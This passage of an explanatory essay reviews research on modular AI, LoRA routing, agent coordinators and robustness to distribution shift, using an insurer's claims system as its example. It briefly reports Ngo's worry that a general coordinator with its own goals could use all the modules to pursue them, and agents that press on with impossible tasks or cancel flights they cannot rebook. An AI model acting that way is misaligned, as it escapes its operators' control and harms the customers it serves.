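Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, separated the benefit of having specialised modules from the difficulty of learning to specialise. They trained about 20,000 networks on artificial tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, the network received two numbers and a label $c$ that said which rule applied, and had to output

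$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

where each rule has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The researchers compared four designs. One was an undivided network. Another had as many modules as there were rules and a router that learned from the whole input. A third had a router that saw only the label, so the numbers could not distract it. In the fourth, the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

The networks with assigned modules did best in most of the comparisons, and their advantage grew with the number of rules. The fully learned modular networks usually outperformed the undivided ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, the undivided networks did about as well and sometimes better. Showing the router only the label helped, but the modules still specialised poorly, and more rules made this worse.

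One common failure is *collapse*, in which the router neglects some modules and makes others handle several rules. Mittal and colleagues measured the worst case for $R$ modules by

$$C=1-R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the average share of the work that module $m$ receives. If four modules each do a quarter of the work, $C$ is 0. If one of them does nothing, $C$ is 1.

The formula for combining outputs shows how collapse can feed on itself. With $L$ as the error, the signal that tells module $m$ how to improve its answer is

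$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}_m}=p_m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}$$

A module that the router gives little weight learns slowly, so its outputs remain poor and training does little to increase its weight. Engineers can counter this by penalising uneven use of the modules, as they do in some large mixture-of-experts models. The penalty doesn't ensure that modules specialise, because a router that chose at random would also use every module equally, and none of them would learn a particular rule.

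These experiments used unlimited fresh data and generic training settings, so careful tuning might reduce the failures. The researchers tested generalisation with larger numbers or longer sequences, under rules the networks had already been trained on, so the results do not show how learned modules would perform under a new rule.

### Data saved by knowing the structure

A task with six inputs, each with ten possible values, has a million combinations. If the effects of the inputs add together, as in the insurer's table of errors, there are only 60 effects to learn.

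*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this argument. In its model, the number of examples an undivided network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while the number a modular network needs does not depend on the input dimensions. This result requires that the true answer is a sum of parts, that the network has the same form, and that each module receives only a low-dimensional projection of the input. The proof also treats the networks as linear functions of their parameters, which real networks are not.

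In practice, a modular network with ordinary training needed more data than an undivided one on a task built from sine waves. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before training to find the input projections that let the modules fit the training data with the smallest weights. They reasoned that a wrong division would need larger weights. On a harder variant with five modules, the test error was 1.30 for the undivided network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular network and 0.39 with the extra step. The method also recognised unseen combinations of pictures placed side by side. The amount of data it needed still grew with the number of dimensions, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

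Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, gave a network the right division from the start. It had one module for each of two inputs, and a shared final part that combined their outputs. The network had to learn the bell-shaped surface

$$f(x_1,x_2)=e^{-2(x_1^2+x_2^2)}$$

from points where the two inputs had the same sign. The researchers then tested it on points where the signs differed. The modular network was typically about as accurate there as on the training region, while a fully connected network had much larger errors. Each module had already learned from both positive and negative values of its own input, so only the pairings were new.

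In two or three of 20 runs, however, the modular network learned a different surface. In a simple version of it, each module attaches the sign of its input to the square, and the final part ignores the sign of the total:

$$\hat{f}(x_1,x_2)=e^{-2\,\left|\,\operatorname{sign}(x_1)\,x_1^2+\operatorname{sign}(x_2)\,x_2^2\,\right|}$$

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, the network's output equals the correct answer. At $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=-0.6$ the two terms cancel, so the network outputs 1 when the correct value is 0.24. The correct surface and the one the network learned both fit the training data perfectly. Having the right modules made the network more likely to learn the correct surface but did not guarantee it.

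Qian and colleagues also looked at how a network could discover the division for itself. They found that networks became modular when the researchers added noise that grew with each neuron's activity, or an equivalent penalty on strong connections from active neurons. But this took a lot of data. To find out that an output ignores some inputs, a learner has to compare nearby points. If it needs about $\beta D$ points within a small cube of side $\Delta$, where $D$ is the number of inputs and each input ranges over a length $\ell$, the total number of points is about

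$$N\approx\beta D\left(\frac{\ell}{\Delta}\right)^{D}$$

If $\ell/\Delta$ is 4, going from two inputs to six multiplies the data needed by 768. The experiments showed the same exponential growth. Modules therefore save the most data when somebody already knows where the divisions should be.

### Modules that train separately

The experiment closest to a system of fixed components used damaged images. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained a network to classify clean images and froze it. For each of six kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and rotation, they then trained a separate module inside the network to undo the damage to its internal features. If a test image was blurred and inverted in colour, the system applied the modules for blur and inversion. The tests covered 160 combinations of two to six kinds of damage,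 none of which occurred in training.

The researchers compared this system with two undivided networks. Both were trained on every kind of damage, with one kind per image, and one was also trained to represent an image in the same way whatever its damage. The modular system had the highest average accuracy in every comparison on handwritten characters, everyday objects and faces, except on faces with two kinds of damage. With five or six kinds, the undivided networks rarely did better than chance.

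Those averages call for some caution because the researchers ran each experiment with three random seeds and reported the one with "the most pedagogical results". With another seed, the procedure placed the modules in different layers, and accuracy on faces was substantially lower. Applying the modules in a different order could also change the result. The system had to be told which kinds of damage each image had, and an insurer facing an unforeseen claim would not have that kind of information.

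*Compositional Interfaces for Compositional Generalization* (Luketina, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in which a shared controller connects modules for different types of observation and action. With ten types of each, 20 of these modules cover 100 pairings. The agents handled pairings that were absent from training, including some that were harder than the training ones. When the researchers added a new type of observation, only its module had to adapt. An insurer that wanted to accept dashcam videos could similarly train a video reader to fit the existing interface. However, the researchers trained the modules and controller together, so the parts could adjust to one another during training, which separately trained components cannot do.

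Doing better on individual steps also does not guarantee doing better on the whole task. *Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following* (2020) compared a modular agent with an undivided one. In unfamiliar surroundings, the modular agent completed 57% of individual subgoals and the undivided one 46%, but the two performed about equally on full sequences of subgoals. When both the type of task and the surroundings were new, neither agent completed any subgoals in the full sequences.

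*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) identifies a general reason why such sequences are difficult. A robot may have one reliable skill for opening a drawer and another for picking up a cup, but opening the drawer may leave its arm in a position from which it never practised picking up cups. Each skill works only from certain starting states, so a new sequence succeeds only if each skill leaves the robot in a state from which the next one works. Before reusing components in a new order, engineers need to know which inputs each one can handle as well as what it does.

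### Libraries of adapters for language models

Language models now have large collections of separately trained modules. Most are *low-rank adapters*, or LoRAs, which are small additions to a frozen model. Where the model multiplies by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model multiplies by

$$W+BA$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 8 columns in $B$ and 8 rows in $A$, the adapter contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A developer can train one adapter for insurance letters and another for medical notes, then attach either to the same model. Because the original weights stay fixed, removing an adapter restores the original model.

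The difficulty is choosing which adapters to use. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) estimates how each adapter would respond to a query, compares the estimate with a stored typical response, and combines the adapters that match best. It does this separately for each matrix that has adapters, and one language model in the experiments had 64 such matrices. *GRAFT* (2026) compares the description of a new task with the adapters' descriptions and keywords, much as Drexler proposed for services. It also trains an adapter for the new task and adds it to the library for use in later tasks.

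When the library contains an adapter for the task, a good router can choose almost as well as a person who knows which one to use. *Semantic Adapter Routing with Fine-Tuning Task Embeddings* (2026) reports scores for two routers, ARIADNE and GRACE. On 11 of the 17 tasks in one group, ARIADNE equalled the score of the task's own adapter. The table shows four of these 17 tasks. In the first three, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the fourth, CommonGen, it writes a sentence using given words.

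| Task | No adapter | Task's own adapter | ARIADNE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| SNLI | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| CommonGen | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

On SNLI and the ANLI task, one of the routers beat the task's own adapter, presumably by using adapters for related tasks. On CommonGen, the model did worse with the adapters GRACE selected than with no adapter. But every task in the table had an adapter trained for it, so none of these tasks was unanticipated.

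*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) also tested tasks that had no adapter of their own. Its router, LORAUTER, matches a query to known tasks using a small set of examples from each, and combines adapters suited to those tasks. When the library contained the correct adapter, LORAUTER achieved 101.2% of that adapter's performance, and it continued to work well with more than 1,500 adapters of mixed quality. On unseen tasks, it scored 5.2 percentage points above earlier routing methods. This is good evidence that better routing improves a library's performance, but it does not show that a library generalises better than one model trained on the same data.

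### When nobody knows the structure

In most of these experiments, modules helped when their boundaries matched the structure of the task, and the researchers knew that structure because they had created the task. A wrong boundary can make a simple task impossible. Suppose the insurer wants to send a claim to a human adjuster whenever two witnesses disagree about whether a traffic light was red or green. One module reads each statement and outputs a score, and the system adds the two scores. The total should be 0 if the witnesses agree and 1 if they disagree. With $a$ for the first module's score and $b$ for the second's,

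$$a_{\text{red}}+b_{\text{red}}=0,\qquad a_{\text{green}}+b_{\text{green}}=0$$

$$a_{\text{red}}+b_{\text{green}}=1,\qquad a_{\text{green}}+b_{\text{red}}=1$$

The first two equations add up to 0 and the last two add up to 2, yet both sums contain the same four scores. No scores can satisfy all four equations, however many claims the system learns from. If the four cases are equally common, the best it can do is output 0.5 every time. An undivided network that reads both statements together could learn the rule easily, and so could a modular one if its designer had thought to include a module that compares statements.

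Salatiello uses the No Free Lunch Theorem to argue for problem-specific modules. The theorem implies that no single set of built-in assumptions suits every possible problem. This argument is reasonable when engineers know the problem, but it gives little guidance on unforeseen tasks, because engineers cannot design a module for a problem that nobody has described. The theorem also covers arbitrary problems that never arise in practice, so it does not rule out a general network that does well on the problems people actually have.

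Training can sometimes find a useful way to divide a task among modules without a designer specifying it. In *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization* (2018), a controller and its modules began with random parameters. The controller learned from the final result which modules to run and in what order, with a small penalty for each step. On arithmetic problems written in several languages, and on images altered by several transformations, the system generalised better than networks without modules, especially to problems with more steps than those in training. However, the researchers had chosen problems made of reusable steps, so a useful division already existed.

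An unforeseen task may still split into the same parts as earlier tasks, as a Polish phone claim does. But detecting a disagreement between witnesses requires comparing their statements, and better routing would not help because no component receives both. The insurer could reduce this risk by also giving the whole claim to a general-purpose model and sending the file to an adjuster when its answer differs from the modular system's. This would use more computation and produce some false alarms, but the designers would not have to guess in advance which pieces of information need to be considered together.

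## Can the part that assigns work to the components stay narrow?

When a customer phones in a claim in Polish, the coordinator has to choose the chain of components. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo argued that combining modules for new tasks is difficult even when each module is good at its own job, and requires a broad understanding of the world. The coordinator of a large project would also have to carry out and monitor a complex plan, perhaps for months. So the coordinator would need the generality that Drexler kept out of the components. Ngo thought this might be dangerous, because a coordinator with goals of its own could use all the modules to pursue them.

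### Dividing the coordinator's work

Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer that the coordinator could itself be built from bounded services. Drexler's scheme already includes services that build missing components, and according to Shah's summary, they can also do this by combining existing services. At the insurer, one service might identify the type of claim, a second propose a chain of components and a third check the result. The services would communicate through defined channels, so engineers could see which components each one had used.

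In the comments on that summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked how such services would cope with anything really new. His example was a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. It would have few past cases to learn from, and a narrow system could easily miss what was different about the new technology. A general-purpose reasoner might manage, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he had no detailed picture of how such services would work. He expected AI to handle increasingly complex tasks because it had been doing so.

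Ngo thought the real disagreement was over whether a divided coordinator could compete with an undivided one. Nobody could test this on broad tasks in 2019, but language models have since made such tests possible.

### A written workflow and an agent loop

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two ways to coordinate language models and tools. In a *workflow*, engineers set the order of the steps beforehand. In an *agent*, a language model chooses the next step. The guide recommends starting with a workflow and moving to an agent only when the task needs decisions that nobody can plan in advance.

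An agent can also consist entirely of fixed components. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, describes it as a language model plus a *harness*, which comprises the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the agent's loop as

$$a_t=\pi(h_t),\qquad o_t=E(a_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=h_t\oplus(a_t,o_t)$$

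where $h_t$ is the history so far, $\pi$ is the model's choice of an action $a_t$, such as a call to a tool, and $E$ is the environment, which returns an observation $o_t$. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the system adds the action and its result to the history. If a tool returns an error, the error becomes part of the history and the model can try something else. The parameters stay the same throughout.

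Suppose a customer phones her insurer in Polish to say that the repair estimate in her letter last week should rise from £1,500 to £2,300, because the garage has since found a bent axle. The insurer's written workflow has a branch for phone calls (transcribe, check, reply) and a branch for foreign letters (translate, check, reply). Her call goes down the phone branch, so the rule checker receives a Polish transcript and finds no accident date it can read. The letter writer then sends her a blank claim form in English.

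An agent with the same components and access to the insurer's records might proceed like this:

1. It calls the transcriber and gets Polish text.
2. It calls the translator and learns that the customer has already sent a letter.
3. It searches the records, finds the letter and takes the accident date from it.
4. It replaces £1,500 with £2,300 and calls the rule checker.
5. It calls the letter writer to confirm the correction.

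The fourth step depends on knowing that a revised estimate replaces the old one. If the agent adds the two together, the insurer will pay £1,500 too much. None of the five components is designed to make that judgement. Engineers could add a branch for corrections, but only if they anticipated the need. For this insurance claim, Ngo was right that the coordinator needs broad knowledge. But it does not need the long-lasting goals that worried him, because the job takes minutes and the insurer can cap payments with a rule the agent cannot change.

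### How errors accumulate

As in long multiplication, every step can go wrong. If a claim takes ten independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

A checker that repairs half the failures reduces the failure rate per step to 2.5%, and the chance of success rises to $0.975^{10}\approx 0.78$.

In practice the steps are often not independent, because one component's mistake becomes the next one's input. Suppose the insurer measured the 95% on clean inputs, and the nine components after the first succeed only 90% of the time on the inputs they receive in use. The chain then succeeds about 37% of the time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can also arise from interactions between components that all work as designed, which supports Drexler's call to test the whole system as well as each component.

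Some claims are also harder than others at every step. If each step succeeds 99% of the time on the ordinary nine tenths of claims and 59% of the time on the unusual tenth, the average is still 95%. About 81% of all claims then get through ten steps without an error, compared with 60% when every claim has a 95% chance at each step. But only $0.59^{10}$, or about 0.5%, of the unusual claims do. An average measured mostly on foreseen tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on unforeseen ones. The checker may not help much on unforeseen tasks either, because it will tend to make the same mistakes as the components if it uses the same language model.

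### Failures in teams of agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several language-model agents share a task. With six expert annotators, they examined seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The failures in the full collection of 1,642 run records fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of the result. At the insurer, these might be a rule checker whose instructions omit revised estimates, a translator that leaves out a detail the rule checker needs, and a letter sent before anything has confirmed the amount.

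Redesigning the systems improved their results, so the underlying models were not the only problem. But those models were from GPT-4o's generation, and the failure rates would probably be lower today. Which failures occur also depends on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that hold private information and act for different parties, such as an insurer and a garage. Some of the earlier failures, such as repeating a finished step, do not arise there, but new ones do. An act that is loyal to one party can also be a failure for the other.

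Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether dividing the work helps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using nine models from three companies and six benchmarks. Every configuration had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks. In one kind of team, a central coordinator directs the other agents, and in another, the agents discuss the task among themselves.

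| Task | Single agent | Central coordinator | Discussion among agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the recipe took a single look-up and every agent could already see the inventory. Across all the benchmarks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

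This is a partial test of Drexler's reply to Ngo, because the single agent is a broad coordinator and the teams divide its work. But the team members were general models in limited roles, whereas Drexler had bounded services in mind. Kim and colleagues' explanation for the losses is close to Ngo's complaint about his essay. A single agent can see the whole history, while team members have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it.

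The researchers also fitted a formula that picked the best design for 87% of the configurations they held out. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the formula requires a single agent's success rate on the task, which nobody has for an unforeseen task. The paper also reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams without communication and 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, but the teams' final error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

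Larger teams also take more computation to run. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that build web applications and found that the text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

### Written steps on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

If a broad coordinator is expensive and unreliable, engineers might do better to write the steps themselves. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written workflows with an agent loop that had the same tools and language model. The workflows scored 0.64 on average over 19 tasks and the agent scored 0.56. The workflows cost \$0.70 per hundred examples and the agent cost \$1.66. On questions about financial reports, the workflow scored 0.75 and the agent 0.32.

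The workflows had a large advantage, though, because the researchers anticipated all 19 tasks and spent about six weeks building and tuning the workflows on examples of each. The agent still did better on seven tasks, including customer service for a retailer, which is probably the closest to handling claims. Similarly, *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) found that a small pool of workflows covered known benchmarks well, but did not test them in new domains.

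*FlowScout* (2026) comes a little closer to testing unforeseen tasks. Its software generates a workflow automatically and chooses the specific tools only when the workflow runs. When the researchers replaced the tools with ones the workflow had not used before, it kept 86% of its original score on one measure and 92% on another, and it still beat an agent loop on both. This is like the insurer replacing its translator with one from another company. The order of the steps still worked, whereas the customer with the bent axle needed a different order.

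Rodionov came closest to comparing the two approaches on unfamiliar problems. He built an agent around OpenAI's Codex and ran it with the same code and prompts on three sets of tasks, including ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover. On ARC-AGI-3, this general agent scored below an agent designed for those games, even though it used a newer language model. The specialised agent's advantage was that its designer had prescribed how to organise the work into levels and attempts, when to reset a game and how to keep a written model of the rules. It had no extra information about the rules of any game.

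Rodionov then gave the general agent one of these features, a short script that reset the game whenever it was over. The agent's instructions already included this convention, but putting it in a script closed roughly 34–60% of the gap. The agent had apparently not been using the information reliably, though the experiment did not rule out that some of the gain came from extra computation.

So a narrow, written procedure can help with a game whose rules nobody has told the system, as long as the designers know something about games in general. An insurer could divide the work the same way. A script would always check for earlier claims by the same customer and enforce the payment limit, and the language model would interpret what the customer wants.

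Rodionov also tried instructing the agent to stop and report any difficulty. When the agent stopped, a script reminded it of the goal and told it to continue. This raised its scores on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points but increased the cost. The script did not help the agent resolve the difficulty, so it would be of little use to an agent that lacked a necessary tool.

### Noticing that no component fits

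When a claim includes the hand-drawn junction sketch, the insurer's coordinator lacks a component it needs and should pass the claim to a person. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise this situation. They ran three strong models on existing tasks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed those tools. This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked 283 of them and confirmed that over 94% of those were impossible.

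On average, the nine models in the test carried on with the impossible tasks between 23.5% and 73.9% of the time. On conversations with retail and airline customers, the range was 25.2% to 99.1%. If 100 of every 10,000 claims at the insurer needed a missing component, the system would process 24 to 74 of them at the average rates. The real figure could be higher, because the researchers told each model to judge whether the task was possible before starting, and a coordinator in use may not be told to do this.

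In one comparison, dividing the coordinator into separate planning and executing agents reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. This somewhat supports Drexler's reply, but the measure covers only impossible tasks, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, avoided this problem by pairing tasks. In each of 263 pairs, the agent should complete one task and decline or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail. The reasons to decline include missing tools, tool failures and conflicting evidence. An agent that acts at random with probability $p$ gets both halves right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right 59.5% of the time, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not much better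 at knowing when to decline. Some agents noticed the problem too late. For example, they cancelled a flight and then found that they could not book another. More recent models may do better on both tests, but the weak link between the two abilities is a reason not to assume that they will.

Components can make the coordinator's job easier by returning an explicit error message when they detect their own failures. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) notes that tool failures are usually silent and that agents treat an empty result as information. If the insurer's search for the Polish customer's letter fails because of a misspelt surname, the agent may conclude that she never wrote. But a search tool often cannot detect that it missed something. The form reader has a similar problem with the sketch, because reading the street names correctly would not trigger an error message.

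### Rearranging known relationships

Language models are not the only way to coordinate fixed parts flexibly. The robot that Battaje and colleagues built to keep a set distance from a target has a coordinator with no general knowledge at all. It has to infer the distance $d$ from vision. When it moves sideways at speed $v$ without turning, the target shifts across its view at a rate of $v/d$. When it moves towards a target of radius $r$, the target appears to grow at a rate of

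$$\frac{2\eta}{\sqrt{1-\eta^2}}\cdot\frac{v}{d},\qquad \eta=\frac{r}{d}$$

At a distance of 2 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, moving sideways shifts a target's apparent position by 0.5 radians per second, whatever the target's size. Moving forwards makes a target with a radius of 10 centimetres appear to grow by only 0.05 radians per second, but one with a radius of 1 metre appears to grow by 0.58. Sideways movement is therefore more informative for small targets and forward movement for large ones.

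Nobody programmed the robot with that rule. Its software keeps an estimate of each quantity and of how uncertain the estimate is. At every moment it calculates how a small change in movement would affect the expected squared error in distance, and adjusts the movement to reduce it:

$$a_{t+1}=a_t-k\,\nabla g(a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the motor command, $g$ the expected error and $k$ a step size. Because $g$ includes the uncertainty, the robot moves in whichever direction will most reduce its uncertainty about the distance. When the researchers removed the relationship for sideways shift, the robot began to move forwards and backwards instead. When they removed the one for apparent growth, it moved from side to side.

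The researchers designed the robot for stationary targets, but it also followed moving ones. A controller with the same built-in relationships and a hand-written strategy followed moving targets less well, and one that used only sideways shift lost track of the distance. A small neural network with memory, trained only on stationary targets, eventually matched the robot, so this result was possible without the built-in relationships. For harder tests, which changed the motors or sensors or added obstacles, the researchers first edited the affected parts of the model by hand. Only the way the parts combined adjusted automatically.

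This coordinator can stay narrow because every part describes a physical quantity in the same mathematical form, together with its uncertainty. The insurer has no formula for how running the translator before the rule checker would improve a settlement. It could still use part of this approach by having each component output a confidence level, so that a doubtful transcript leads to a second attempt or a call to the customer.

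Battaje and colleagues also suggest a way to detect a missing relationship. If the robot keeps receiving measurements that its model cannot explain, the conditions in which they occur may show where to add a part. This method would miss the change in the whiplash tariff, as would a monitor that watches incoming claims.

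## How well does a system that no longer learns cope with changed conditions?

A fixed component stays as accurate as it was at release only while its inputs, and the right answers to them, stay much the same. After a change, it can use only what it learned in training and the information in its current input. Researchers have proved some limits on how well this can work, and have tested it on hospital records, board games and paid freelance work.

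### A limit on error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on how often a trained classifier will be wrong after a distribution shift. It covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a claim needs a human adjuster. Write $\epsilon_S(h)$ for the error rate of a classifier $h$ on the old data, called the source, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ for its error rate on the new data, called the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error,

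$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda$$

The divergence $d$ measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that matter to classifiers of the type in use. It is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of such classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees on old inputs and how often it disagrees on new ones. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of the error rates on old and new inputs that any single classifier of that type could achieve.

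For example, the insurer might buy a competitor and start sending the competitor's claims through its own classifier. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of the old claims, the divergence is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.03, then

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le 0.05+\tfrac12(0.2)+0.03=0.18$$

The classifier will be wrong on at most 18% of the competitor's claims. The true error rate could be far lower, because the bound allows for the worst case.

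The insurer can measure the first term on old claims that its adjusters have settled. To estimate the divergence, it can train another classifier to tell which company a claim came from, which requires no right answers for the new claims. The estimate is 2 minus twice the sum of that classifier's error rates on the two companies' claims. If the divergence is 0.2, even the best such classifier mistakes about 45% of each company's claims for the other's, barely better than guessing.

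The insurer can't estimate $\lambda$ this way, because $\lambda$ includes errors on the new claims, which nobody can count without the right answers. If the competitor's claims look exactly like the insurer's, the divergence is zero. But if a clause in the competitor's policies reverses the right decision on 30% of those claims, any classifier must be wrong on each affected claim under one company's policies or the other's, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.30. Without the clause, $\lambda$ could be close to zero. The insurer can't work out which case it is in from its old records and the competitor's unsettled claims, because they would be identical in both. With the clause, its classifier would be wrong on between 25% and 35% of the new claims.

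Some methods aim to handle changed conditions by making a network represent old and new inputs similarly. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) observes that most of these methods ignore $\lambda$, the lowest combined error a single classifier can achieve on the old and new data, because it is unknown. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the difference between the two sets of data may not be enough when no single classifier does well on both.

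A more powerful model does not make the bound more useful. A flexible enough network might bring $\lambda$ close to zero, but flexible networks can also distinguish almost any two sets of inputs. The divergence then approaches its maximum of 2, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. For large networks, the formula is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the error rate.

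### What a robust system must have learned

The bound concerns one shift at a time. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system must have learned a causal model of its environment to cope with a wide range of shifts. A *causal model* specifies what would happen if something changed one of the variables, whereas a purely statistical model records only which values tend to occur together.

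One theorem concerns an agent making a decision whose value depends on the state of the world. A shift is an outside change to some of the variables, such as forcing one to a particular value, or a mixture of such changes in known proportions. The agent receives a description of the shift and has to choose well without retraining. If it chooses optimally under every such shift, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct the causal relationships among all the variables that affect the outcome. Exceptions require numerical coincidences in the environment.

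A small case shows how decisions can reveal causes. Before paying for a repair, the insurer can send an engineer to look for hidden damage. An inspection costs £100 and saves £400 if it finds something, so it is worthwhile when the chance of hidden damage is above 25%. Let $a$ be the chance that a high-speed collision causes hidden damage. The claim form shows neither the speed nor the damage. Now consider a shift in which a fraction $q$ of the cars have high-speed collisions, while the rest have a new design that rules out hidden damage. The overall chance of hidden damage is $qa$, so an optimal system starts to order inspections when

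$$q\,a=0.25$$

If it starts at $q=0.5$, then $a$ must be 0.5. Anyone who watches the system's decisions at different values of $q$ can work out that half of all high-speed collisions cause hidden damage, although nobody asked the system about causes.

A system that estimated $a$ at 0.4 would start inspecting only at $q=0.625$. Between 0.5 and 0.625 it would wrongly skip inspections, at a cost of up to £25 per claim. A system can therefore have small errors in its causal model and still have small losses. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that if an agent's losses are small, the causal model recovered from its decisions is wrong by an amount roughly proportional to those losses, though it may lack weak causal links.

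The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a particular treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that matched the doctor would need similar knowledge.

They also prove the converse, that a system with an accurate causal model can work out a good decision after any shift of this type that it knows about, without further learning. In this theory, a system fails after a shift because it lacks knowledge, so fixing its parameters does no harm if it already has the knowledge it needs.

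Old records may not show what causes what. Richens and Everitt consider a system trained on pairs of features and labels, such as symptoms and diseases. However many pairs it receives, they generally do not reveal whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease, unless the designers add further assumptions. The system needs to know this to adapt to a change in either one. Language models may do better than this suggests, because they learn from text in which people describe causes and the results of experiments.

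The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent copes with changes to every variable in its environment. An agent that copes with fewer changes may need less causal knowledge. The proof also covers only decisions that do not alter the state of the world, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further. A more serious gap for unforeseen tasks is that the theorem leaves out changes that add new variables. It covers a rise in the share of high-speed collisions, but not the first hand-drawn sketch of a junction, because no variable in the old system represented the sketch's lines and arrows.

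### General agents and narrow components

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned from new conditions to new goals. They considered agents that pursue sequences of up to $n$ subgoals in an environment whose rules do not change. For any such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. The researchers proved that anyone can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

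$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an outcome has a true probability of 50%, the behaviour of an agent that performs as well as possible on sequences of up to 51 subgoals must contain enough information to determine that probability to within 10 percentage points. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could, the margin is 14 points. Long tasks therefore require an accurate model of the world, even for an agent that often fails. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

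The researchers also showed that an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action need not have such a model. They built one that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so its behaviour contains no information about them.

This suggests that the components of the insurer's system need different knowledge. The transcriber's job ends when it produces the text, so it has no long sequence of subgoals to plan. It must cope with accents, bad phone lines and mumbling callers, but changes in insurance law do not affect it. The coordinator plans over many steps. To handle the Polish customer's revised estimate, it had to predict what each component would return and how that would help with the next step. The theorems are about idealised agents, and a language model that manages claims fits their definitions only loosely, but they are consistent with the evidence that coordinators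 need broad knowledge.

Narrow jobs can require broad knowledge too. To translate "the lorry hit the bank", a translator has to know that lorries hit earth banks more often than financial ones, but that this may not hold in a city centre. A critic might say that a component that must know so much about the world is no longer narrow. Drexler's reply, as in his point about Google's translation system, is that broad knowledge can serve a bounded task. The theorems are consistent with this because, as Richens and colleagues point out, they prove that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, but not how the agent uses it.

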